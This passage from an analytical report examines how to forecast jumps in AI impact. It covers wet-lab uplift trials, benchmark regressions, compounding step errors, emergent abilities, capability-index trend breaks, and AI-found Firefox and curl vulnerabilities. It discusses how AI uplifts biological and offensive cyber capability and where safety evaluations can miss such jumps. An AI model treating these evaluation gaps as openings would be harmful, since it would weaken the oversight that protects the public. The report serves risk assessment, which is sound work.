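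Forecasters had expected AI to help much more than it did. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 77 people made before the trial's results were known. The group included superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, as well as biosecurity experts and virologists. The median prediction was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. High benchmark scores may have led some forecasters to overestimate how much AI would help, but forecasters also overestimated how well novices would do without it.

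### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Trials with people are too slow to repeat for every release. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025 and the paper came out in February 2026, the same month as Opus 4.6. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a shortcut: fit a statistical model to past trials, then use a new version's benchmark scores to predict its uplift. They define uplift U as the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it, and suggest a regression of the form

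U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ.

Each B is a score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight estimated from past trials. A developer would run the benchmarks on each new minor version and run human trials only for spot checks and for versions whose predicted uplift exceeds a set limit. The weights would also show which benchmarks are worth running, because a benchmark that doesn't help predict uplift would get a weight near zero.

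To estimate the weights, researchers would need trials of many versions on the same task, with similar participants, the same time limit and the same grading. They would also need more trials than benchmarks, or the equation could fit past results perfectly without predicting new ones. The published evaluations fall far short of this. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine evaluations of AI help on harmful tasks, eight of which concern biological, chemical or similar weapons. Four of the nine don't give a sample size, and only one has public data.

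The longest series on a single task compares three Claude models on a virology protocol. Uplift was 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. Three results can support an equation with at most two benchmarks. Opus 4.6 would be the obvious back-test, but the trial conditions changed. The AI group's score fell, but the control group also had one day less than before, so the ratio between the two groups' scores may not have fallen.

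Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured uplift varied between trials. In its own system card, the model's uplift on a planning task was 2.1. In the next card it was 1.5 on a task that Vaccaro and colleagues describe in the same words, and on the virology protocol it was 1.32. No equation based only on benchmark scores could explain these differences, because a model's scores are the same in every trial. The differences are about as large as the gaps between versions that the equation is supposed to predict.

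Even with better data, the method would be least reliable when a jump occurs. A regression works best within the range of past results, and a model that causes a jump is probably outside it. If some benchmarks are saturated, their scores will hardly change and the predicted uplift will be too low. The prediction might then stay below the threshold for a human trial, and nobody would discover the error. The ratio is also undefined if nobody in the control group succeeds, because its denominator is then zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability.

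Better inputs would reduce the problem of saturation. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory to identify which benchmark tasks still distinguish between models. They found that many no longer do, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks. Averaging over all tasks would dilute those gains, so a forecaster should fit the equation to the difficult tasks alone.

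Newer benchmarks are also designed to resemble laboratory work more closely. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 routine tasks in November 2026. Agents must interpret raw experimental data, including failed experiments and ambiguous images, instead of the clean figures scientists select for papers. OpenAI reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Such a test might predict uplift better than knowledge questions do, but only new trials with people could confirm this.

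### Rare harms and slow benefits

The most serious harm is so rare that we can learn almost nothing about the risk from years without it. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. It would rise to 0.7% if a future trial showed that AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%.

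Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly probability at 0.3% and another at 0.7%. The chance of a year without such an outbreak is 99.7% on the lower forecast and 99.3% on the higher one, so a year without one is only slight evidence for the lower forecast. It would take about 170 such years to double the odds in its favour. The absence of an outbreak could also mean that safeguards worked or that nobody capable had tried to cause one. If an outbreak did happen, investigators might never learn whether an AI model had contributed. Mozilla, by contrast, could check a forecast of Firefox bug fixes within weeks.

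Benefits are easier to count, but they take time to appear. *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* (Igiogbe, 2026) describes how researchers at the Arc Institute used Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. In 2025 they built the most promising designs, and some produced working viruses. These were the first viable genomes of this kind designed by an AI. Researchers can count working designs, but to compare model versions fairly they would also need to know how many designs were built and tested, because a laboratory with a bigger budget can test more designs and find more that work without having a better model.

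Discoveries are harder to count because scientists may disagree about them. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI agents at its biology laboratory had found an unusual DNA pattern in the genetic code of viruses. By early October the announcement was causing controversy, according to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). A forecast of the number of AI discoveries would need rules for how to treat disputed cases and how much of the work the AI must have done.

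New drugs take longest of all. Researchers may identify a promising compound in weeks with a new model, but testing it in the laboratory, in animals and in several stages of clinical trials usually takes years. By then, developers have released many more models, so a count of approved drugs can't show what one version contributed. The number of candidates entering trials would change sooner, but it would also rise if companies tested weaker candidates.

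None of these results shows a jump in domain impact between two neighbouring versions of a general-purpose model. The closest evidence is a difference in graded plans from one Anthropic trial, where uplift was 1.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.5 for Opus 4. Only the result for Opus 4 was statistically significant, and nobody carried out the plans.

### A small effect or a hidden one?

One interpretation of this evidence is that physical work makes jumps in impact smaller. However good a model's advice is, cells take time to grow, experiments fail, and people need practice. Working scientists seem to have a similar experience to Active Site's novices. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but it helps them less in the laboratory. If physical work does have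 this effect, even a large improvement in benchmark scores would change biological outcomes only slowly.

A jump may already have begun without anyone measuring it. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026) that biosecurity professionals rely too much on lack of laboratory experience as a safeguard, because misuse may require only basic skills. Active Site's data give this some support, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, far more than the researchers had expected. But far fewer completed the other two core tasks, so the argument doesn't hold for every kind of laboratory work.

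The evidence for dampening is good for novices using mid-2025 models, but it can't be extended to the models of late 2026. The reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND gives a specific reason to expect a larger effect now, because some of the errors that held participants back have disappeared. Forecasters who knew the 2025 result, but made their predictions before the reanalysis came out, expected only a small change. Their median prediction for a repeat in 2026 was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and half predicted between 6% and 7.5%. With 77 people in the group, one more success would raise the result by 1.3 percentage points.

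If a new model raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, a repeat of Active Site's laboratory trial, the largest of its kind, would probably detect the change at the same sample size. It would probably not detect a rise from 5% to 10%, even though that would double the success rate. An 80% chance of detecting that rise would require about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as Active Site recruited.

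## How a small change in score becomes a large change in outcomes

A rise from 5% to 10% adds only five points to a score, but it doubles the number of successes. The mismatch between scores and outcomes can be much larger when a task has many steps, when scores are near a test's ceiling, when people can check only so many results, or when buyers won't pay more than a certain price. It can also grow when old problems pile up until a model can find them. The worked examples below use invented round numbers, except where the text names a source.

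### Chained steps

Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and any error ends the attempt. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is

success = p^n.

In a 30-step task, raising p, the chance of completing each step, from 0.90 to 0.97 raises the chance of finishing from about 4% to 40%. The score on a test of single steps would rise by 7 points, while the number of finished tasks would grow more than ninefold.

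Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to give the number of steps H that a model completes with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 7 steps without an error. At 97% accuracy that rises to 23 steps, and at 99% to 69. When accuracy is already high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge, in which the model looks up numbers in a list and keeps a running total. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in one response, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. If those are the lengths at which each model succeeds half the time, the same calculation gives error rates of about 0.03% and 0.16% per step, a difference far too small to measure with an ordinary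 benchmark of short questions.

The ninefold increase requires all the tasks to be about 30 steps long. In a project with 100 tasks of 5 steps, 100 of 30 steps and 100 of 100 steps, the same improvement in p only about doubles the expected number of finished tasks, from 63 to 131. The gain is smaller because the model could already do most of the short tasks and still fails most of the longest.

A forecaster needs to know how far each attempt got to see the effect of chaining. AISI publishes the average for its 32-step network attack, which is 16 steps for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mythos Preview. If all steps were equally hard and the first failure ended the attempt, those averages would imply a per-step success rate, p, of about 0.953 and 0.976, and completion rates of 22% and 46%. The actual completion rates were zero and 30%. Ten attempts per model are too few to reject the formula, but a few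 unusually hard steps in the second half of the chain would produce this shortfall.

The Firefox record partly fits this mechanism. One bug Mozilla has described appears only when edge cases in distant parts of the browser coincide, so a model had to get every condition right to cause a crash. But another needs only a very small test case that adds more than 65,535 rows to a table. Mozilla doesn't report where failed searches stopped, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 271 bugs depended on long chains. The published curl record lists findings but not failed attempts, so it can't be used to test this mechanism.

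### Errors that spread and errors that models catch

The formula ignores changes in difficulty and any chance to repair a mistake. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a version that measures a task's length by the time it takes a human. In this version, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time, so its success rate has a half-life. If it has a 50% chance of completing a day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

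Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. It can be written as

success(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k),

where T is the 50% time horizon. With k = 1, the failure rate is constant. With k below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for humans. The choice of k matters a great deal for a forecast, as the case of a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours illustrates:

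| | k = 1 | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3 h 13 min | 1 h 31 min |
| 99% horizon | 9 min | 31 seconds |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% |
| Success on a 40-hour task once the 50% horizon reaches 20 hours | 25% | 35% |

A new version that doubled the horizon would quadruple the success rate on the 40-hour task if k were 1, but would multiply it by only 1.7 if k were 0.6.

METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A constant failure rate predicts a factor of 3.1, so the measurements correspond to a Weibull shape parameter k between about 0.63 and 0.82. The data aren't enough to determine horizons at very high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's log-logistic curve fit about equally well, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long.

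*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce a curve with k below 1. Agents fail the hard tasks early, so easy tasks make up most of the later successes. A k below 1 therefore doesn't show that agents become more reliable as they work.

Zhao also tested whether a step gets harder inside a longer task. Qwen3-8B did the same 24 arithmetic steps on their own and as the first half of a 48-step task. It got all 24 right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long ones. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added just 144 tokens. When Zhao set the second half as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, errors fell to about the level of the short task. So p can depend on n, and a forecaster who measures p on short tasks can overestimate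 performance on long ones.

Errors can also cause further errors. When Sinha and colleagues added mistakes to the record of a model's earlier answers, the model made more mistakes of its own. Larger models were just as vulnerable, but models that reason before answering were not. METR read transcripts and found that a newer model was much better at adapting to its mistakes than GPT-4, which tended to repeat unsuccessful actions.

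A harness can catch errors too. Suppose it detects 80% of failed steps and allows one retry. The success rate per step becomes

p′ = p + 0.8 × (1 − p) × p.

Checks raise a model's per-step success rate from 0.90 to 0.972, so it finishes 43% of 30-step tasks, slightly more than a model with a rate of 0.97 finishes without checks. With the same checks, the better model finishes 82%. Upgrading to the better model therefore multiplies task success by 9.5 without checks but only by 1.9 with them. Mozilla's harness already tested suspected bugs by running code before Mythos Preview arrived, so the compounding of per-step gains probably explains less of the April increase than the simple formula suggests.

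### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities themselves appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then improved sharply. On a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design was the reason, but PaLM, a larger model of the same general type, later scored above chance.

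Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring. If the answer to a sum has L digits and all of them must be right, accuracy is roughly p^L, where p is the chance of getting one digit right, so accuracy can rise sharply while p improves smoothly. When they rescored GPT-3's answers by the number of wrong digits, the jump disappeared. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. They acknowledged that digits aren't really independent, as the formula assumes, and that some abilities might still emerge abruptly.

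Wei and colleagues had already raised the scoring explanation and considered it incomplete, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to give credit for. Later work partly supports both sides. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice benchmarks with continuous metrics and still found that performance rose sharply only once the model's error in predicting ordinary text had fallen below a threshold.

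Chance also affects whether and when a model learns a skill. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting values. On some tasks the copies split into a group that had learned the skill and a group that had not, even under continuous metrics. As models grew, the share of successful copies rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that during training the probability a model assigned to the correct next word stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive snapshots, at a different point in each run. The jump came earlier, on average, in larger models.

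The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. This is a fair reading of the evidence, although most experiments on random variation used models far smaller than today's leading ones. If large models behave the same way, a forecast for a single training run should treat success and failure as separate possible outcomes, because their average would not describe either one.

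Signals inside a model may give some warning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicted when individual training runs would develop induction heads, components that help a model continue a repeated pattern. The method passed a blind test and gave no false alarms on 18 runs in which the researchers had blocked the ability. But it requires access to the model during training and works only for abilities whose internal precursors are known, so outsiders couldn't have used it to predict the Firefox result.

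### When the outcome itself is all-or-nothing

A researcher can give partial credit for a sum with one wrong digit, but an exploit that fails at the last step doesn't run the attacker's code, and a patch that a maintainer rejects doesn't fix anything. In such cases the outcome itself jumps sharply, so changing the metric won't remove the jump.

Smooth metrics still help, because p is easier to extrapolate than p^n, but a small error in p can become a large error in the forecast of outcomes. If a forecaster expects p to be 0.95, the predicted chance of finishing 30 steps is 21%. If p is actually 0.94 or 0.96, the chance is 16% or 29%. For small errors, the percentage error in p^n is about n times the percentage error in p.

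A quantity that changes smoothly with scale may still not predict the test score. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) examines multiple-choice tests. On one science benchmark, the log-probability of the correct answer closely tracked training computation for about 90% of questions. The share fell to 40% when the correct answer was compared only with the listed alternatives. A model can give the right answer more probability and still choose a wrong one whose probability has grown faster. Switching to a continuous score didn't restore the relationship.

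A count, such as the number of bugs fixed in Firefox, is easier to forecast than whether a single exploit succeeds, because it adds up hundreds of separate successes and failures. If the bugs differ in difficulty, models become able to handle them at different times, so the total rises more gradually.

### Ceilings

A ceiling doesn't cause a change in outcomes, but it can hide one that is coming. Odds reveal more than percentages near the top of a scale:

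odds = score / (1 − score).

CyberGym scores rose from 0.67 for Opus 4.6 to 0.83 for Mythos Preview, which raised the odds of success from 2.0 to 4.9, a factor of about 2.4. Opus 4.6 had also gained 16 points over its predecessor, but its odds had only doubled. According to Epoch AI, XBOW, a security company with access to Mythos Preview, reports results on its own benchmark as odds.

The calculation requires the benchmark's true ceiling, c, because the odds should be score / (c − score). Using the revised score of 73.8% for Opus 4.6, the odds increase by a factor of 2.0 if the ceiling is 95%, but by 6.6 if flawed tasks lower it to 85%. A very large increase in odds may therefore mean only that scores are close to the ceiling.

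When both models score 100%, no formula can predict the difference in their outcomes from those scores. A model that solves 35 challenges ten times each without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.9%, even if all 350 attempts were independent. One model might fail 0.8% of the time and another 0.01%, and both would probably get perfect or nearly perfect scores. On a chain of 100 steps of similar difficulty, the first would succeed 45% of the time and the second 99%.

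When models tie on an easier test but not on a harder one, it is a sign that the easier test missed a difference between them. For example, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview tied on Cybench but were far apart on Anthropic's exploit tests. The Firefox record is consistent with a gain that Cybench missed, though the exploit tests measured a different skill. The model's scan of curl found little, so it does not support such a gain.

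### Checking capacity

People must check a model's reports before anyone fixes a bug. If N reports arrive each week, reviewers can check R of them, and a share q are real, then

confirmed bugs = q × min(N, R).

If reviewers can check 100 reports a week, raising q, the share of reports that are real bugs, from 5% to 90% increases the number of confirmed bugs from 5 to 90 a week, an 18-fold increase. The new model could achieve this without finding more real bugs if the old one was already producing at least 1,800 reports a week, 90 of them real. If the old model produced only 200 reports a week, 10 of them real, filtering out every false report could raise the number of confirmed bugs from 5 to at most 10.

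A benchmark that only measures whether a model finds a known flaw misses this effect, because it doesn't penalise false alarms. A forecaster would detect the effect by looking for a rise in the share of reports that are confirmed and a queue of unread reports.

Mozilla's experience fits well. Mozilla says that anyone could prompt a model to report a "problem" with little effort, while maintainers needed much more time to respond, and that this changed within a few months. But its harness was already filtering reports before the switch to Mythos Preview, so the new model may have improved q by much less than in the example. Mozilla also increased its capacity by bringing in more people to write and review fixes.

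Curl's record fits too, since confirmed vulnerabilities rose as the quality of reports improved, but that improvement began before Mythos Preview's announcement.

### Price thresholds

If one run costs c dollars and finds a bug with probability s, the average cost of a bug is

cost per bug = c / s.

A rise in success rate from 0.2% to 2% would barely be visible on a chart of pass@1 scores, but at $50 a run it cuts the average cost of finding a bug from $25,000 to $2,500. A buyer willing to pay up to $10,000 a bug would buy none at the first price and as many as the model could find at the second.

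Demand across a whole market changes less abruptly because buyers have different limits on what they will pay per bug. Suppose those limits are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $1,000 to $100,000. About 30% of buyers would buy at $25,000 and 80% at $2,500, so the tenfold fall in cost would multiply the number of buyers by 2.7. Token prices also change between versions. Mythos Preview's is five times higher, so a run might cost $250 instead of $50. At a 2% success rate, each bug would then cost $12,500, still too expensive for the buyer with a $10,000 limit.

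The best evidence for a price threshold would be organisations starting to pay for searches themselves soon after the cost per confirmed bug falls. The Firefox record can't provide this evidence, because Mozilla hasn't published what its searches cost and Anthropic offered its partners free credits. Someone else ran the scan of curl, so the project never had to decide whether the result was worth the price.

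### Accumulated stock

A simple formula shows how fast a backlog runs out once a model can find a certain kind of bug. Let S be the number of such bugs in the code, h the share that a search finds each month and a the number that programmers add each month. Then

bugs found this month = h × S
next month's stock = (1 − h) × S + a.

Suppose programmers added two bugs of this kind every month for 20 years and nobody could find them. There would then be 480 bugs. If programmers keep adding two a month, a model that finds half of the remaining bugs each month will find 240 in the first month, 121 in the second, about 62 in the third and eventually only two a month. A forecaster who multiplied the first month's figure by 12 would expect the model to find 2,880 bugs in a year, about six times as many as exist.

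The clearest signs of this mechanism would be old bugs and a yield that falls while the model and effort stay constant. Firefox had old bugs, but a falling yield is harder to check because Mozilla has changed its methods and models. In May, Mozilla said it had not yet found all of the browser's hidden bugs and planned to scan new code changes as they arrived. Those scans would catch newly added bugs, so the number found should eventually depend more on how much code programmers write than on the backlog of old bugs.

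Sometimes there are also no bugs of a particular kind left to find. Mozilla's logs contain many attempts to escape the browser's sandbox by a method that researchers had used before. All of them failed because Mozilla had already changed the design to block that method, so a better model wouldn't have found more bugs of that kind.

The Mythos Preview scan of curl found few bugs, but a record number of vulnerabilities were confirmed within weeks. Earlier AI scanners had therefore left many bugs to find, and the poor yield of a single scan was weak evidence that few remained.

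### When the factors multiply

Several moderate improvements can multiply into a twelvefold increase. If a new model finds twice as many real bugs per dollar, the budget triples, and the share of reports that are real doubles, the number of confirmed bugs rises twelvefold, provided reviewers can keep up. If reviewers are already at full capacity, the first two changes only lengthen the queue, and the number of confirmed bugs doubles. Anthropic's scan of open-source projects ran into this limit, whereas Mozilla had enough people to avoid most of it.

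## Trend lines and forecasters tested against the 2026 models

Forecasters who know how a model's ability affects outcomes still have to predict how able the next model will be. They can extend a trend line or ask people who follow the field. In early 2026, forecasts made both ways predicted better models but underestimated the improvement. Forecasts of effects outside testing could also be wrong, even when the forecaster had predicted the models' abilities correctly.

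### From scores to a trend line

Ho and colleagues propose using their capability index to detect, among other things, a rapid acceleration in AI progress. The index is fitted to put models and benchmarks on one scale, so the models needn't all be tested on the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap to link them. The forecaster then plots the record-setting models' scores against their release dates and extends a straight line through the points.

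Anthropic introduced its own version, the Anthropic ECI or AECI, in the system card for Mythos Preview. It draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks link the two sets, so AECI scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic keeps the best configuration of each model and ignores any model that doesn't set a new record. That left eight models up to Opus 4.6, with a trend line rising about 13.6 AECI points a year.

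Extending a trend line for a capability index predicts only future index scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) gives a method for predicting performance on a particular task. The method reduces the benchmark scores of about 100 public models to a few underlying capability numbers. It then fits an S-shaped curve relating those numbers to weaker models' results on a harder task, and extends the curve to predict a stronger model's result. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used it to predict how well GPT-4 would work as an agent from simpler tests that didn't involve agents. To predict a new model's Firefox bug count this way, a forecaster would have needed counts from several models in the same harness, but in February 2026 only Opus 4.6 had a published count.

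Developers can also extrapolate from pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss can forecast a model's strength at the end of pretraining. Loss is measured before the reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code, among other things, so a forecast from loss would miss any gain made at that stage. Outsiders couldn't have made such a forecast for Mythos Preview. OpenAI published its loss trend in November 2026 and Anthropic published its own in December.

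### The bend at Mythos Preview

To test for acceleration, Anthropic split its trend at a chosen model, the breakpoint, and divided the slope after it by the slope before it. It tried the three models before Mythos Preview as breakpoints and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6. However, the segment after the Opus 4.6 break contained only two models, released two months apart.

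The ratio of actual to expected gain depends heavily on the announcement date. At 13.6 points a year, a forecaster in February would have expected a gain of about 2.3 points between Opus 4.6 on 5 February and an announcement on 7 April. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the trend line. If Opus 4.6 was exactly on the line, the actual gain was about 8.1 points, or 3.6 times the expected gain. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the expected gain would have been 3.4 points and the ratio 2.4.

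The score was also uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, leaving few that could measure its level precisely. Anthropic estimated the error by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This method measures how much the score depends on which existing benchmarks are included, but not how new, harder ones would have changed it. Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

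The newest model in any index has this problem, so perhaps every release appears to break from the trend at first and returns to it once harder tests are available. To check, Anthropic ran a walk-forward analysis, which refitted the whole index at each past release date using only the data available then, and looked at whether the newest model appeared to depart from the trend. This is a proper back-test, but the card doesn't give its result, so readers don't know how many earlier models would have set off a false alarm. Anthropic does say that the historical trend had been steady enough for a real departure to be detectable.

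The slope ratios could not have warned anyone in February, because calculating them requires Mythos Preview's own score. But a forecaster could have known that the slopes of such trend lines can change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in its index in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. A forecaster who extended the index's trend from before April 2024 for two years would have predicted only about half the gain that followed.

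### One step up or a steeper line

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. According to its system card, Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the old trend line, well within the error. Opus 4.8 was on the line. Opus 5, released in July, was the first Opus model above it, but Anthropic saw no further change of slope. By September, Mythos 5.1 was about as far above the line as other recent Mythos models, and Anthropic concluded that the jump was a one-time event that had moved the whole line upward without making it steeper.

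Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence for this than it looks. It belongs to a different class from the Mythos models, and it was released nine days after Mythos Preview, so its developer had little time to apply anything learned from that model. The September comparison is better evidence because both sides are Mythos models.

METR reached a less reassuring view in November, after more than eleven weeks of work at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. With all developers' models included, the figure was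 1.4.

The two accounts, a single step and a steeper line, are hard to tell apart using the index data alone. Suppose the old slope of 13.6 points a year continued, except for one step of 5.8 points halfway through a twelve-month period. Growth over the year, measured from end to end, would be 1.4 times the old rate. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced models would give about 1.6 times the old rate, because such a fit exaggerates a step in the middle. That fitted rate is inside METR's interval.

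The cause matters more for a forecast. Anthropic traced the step to particular advances by human researchers, which may not recur. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October, and better models could keep the acceleration going. Outsiders can't weigh these explanations properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

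Index scores also change after publication because Anthropic refits the whole index when it adds models. In the July card, Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and Opus 5 scored 162.1. In September, Mythos 5 scored 159.5, Opus 5 scored 160.7, and Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0. Comparing Opus 5's July score with Mythos 5.1's September score gives a decline of 0.1 points, while the September fit shows a gain of 1.3. Anyone writing a forecasting question about an index should therefore specify which edition will settle it. The 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 is also wide, at 10.8 points, or more than nine months of progress at the old rate.

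### The cyber index

A general capability index combines cyber skill with other skills, so models with similar scores can differ in cyber ability. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were statistically tied on the AECI, but Mythos 5 wrote 132 complete exploits on ExploitBench and Opus 5 wrote 99. To measure cyber skill separately, Epoch AI built a Cyber-ECI from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, correcting for tests where the highest achievable score is below 100%.

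The April version of Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with an interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and a test of attacks on blockchain contracts. Most of the tests in the index measure exploitation, so the lead is weak evidence of how well the model finds bugs.

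Epoch AI updated the index in July. Its *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol joined the Mythos models far above the earlier trend. Now that a second company's model has scored that high, Mythos Preview's result is less likely to be a fluke of one laboratory or one set of tests. It is still unclear whether cyber ability will keep rising faster, because each company could have made a single large jump.

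This distinction affects forecasts of when the same abilities will be freely available. AISI and the security company Irregular placed GLM 5.2, a model with downloadable weights, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which were released four to seven months earlier. If open-weight models always trail by that interval, one would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. If they instead follow the old trend, they would also have to make up Mythos Preview's seven-month lead over that trend, which moves the date to between March and June 2027. Epoch AI left the question open because of the break in the trend.

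### Doubling times for cyber tasks

AISI tracks cyber ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability. More than a third of the task lengths are times recorded from experts, and the rest are estimates. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which understates what models can do but keeps results for old and new models comparable.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other series gave similar results. AISI derived a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks. Lyptus Research found 5.7 months for offensive cyber tasks since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six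 months, safety researchers find*.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both of AISI's trends by a wide margin. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Six months of growth would have raised that to 27 minutes at the slower rate and 39 at the faster one, so halving the doubling time changed the forecast by only 12 minutes. Mythos Preview had a perfect record on AISI's tasks of more than eight hours, but six tasks are too few to establish an eight-hour horizon. Sonnet 4.5 may also have been somewhat below the best models of its time, but neither caveat could explain such a large gap.

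The test of leaving out one model at a time had not indicated this. It shows that no single past model determined the slope, but the next model can still deviate from the trend line.

AISI didn't replace the 4.7-month doubling time with a new one. It said that the two models might be an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one, and that its longest task, at 12 hours, was too short to measure them well. The 4.7-month figure therefore describes progress up to February 2026. A forecaster who used it at the end of the year would be relying on a trend that the two models had already exceeded.

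### Why seven months ahead isn't a number of bugs

"Seven months ahead" means that a model on the old trend would have reached the same index score seven months later. The Firefox figures show what goes wrong when this lead is used to forecast bugs.

If Opus 4.6 was on the trend, Mythos Preview, which came two months later and was seven months ahead of the trend, was nine months of ordinary progress beyond Opus 4.6. Mozilla's fixes in April were about 6.5 times the monthly average for February and March. If fixes grow at a constant rate with progress on the index, they double with every 3.3 months of ordinary progress. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 Firefox bugs a month throughout 2025 while the models' cyber scores climbed steadily, but this rate would have given a twelvefold rise over the year.

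A forecaster working before the event would have made the opposite mistake. In 2025, models improved while the number of fixes stayed flat, so the obvious estimate of the effect was zero. Fixes had tripled by February and March, after Anthropic's scan with Opus 4.6, but a single increase is a poor basis for estimating a rate.

An error in the lead also grows when the lead is used to forecast fixes. At the 3.3-month rate, a lead of 3 months would give about a threefold rise in fixes, and a lead of 13 months would give a 23-fold rise. Both leads are within Epoch AI's interval.

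The same advance also brings more bugs within reach in some projects than in others. Suppose an old model could find bugs that would take an expert up to 4 hours, and a new one can find bugs that would take up to 11. If a browser has 20 bugs below the old limit and 200 between the two limits, the number within reach rises elevenfold. In a library where other scanners have cleared out the easy bugs and only one lies between the limits, the same model, with the same index score, finds just that one.

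A lead measured in months is still good for predicting dates, such as when a rival will catch up. A forecaster needs the project's own past counts to predict numbers of bugs.

### What people expected of the models

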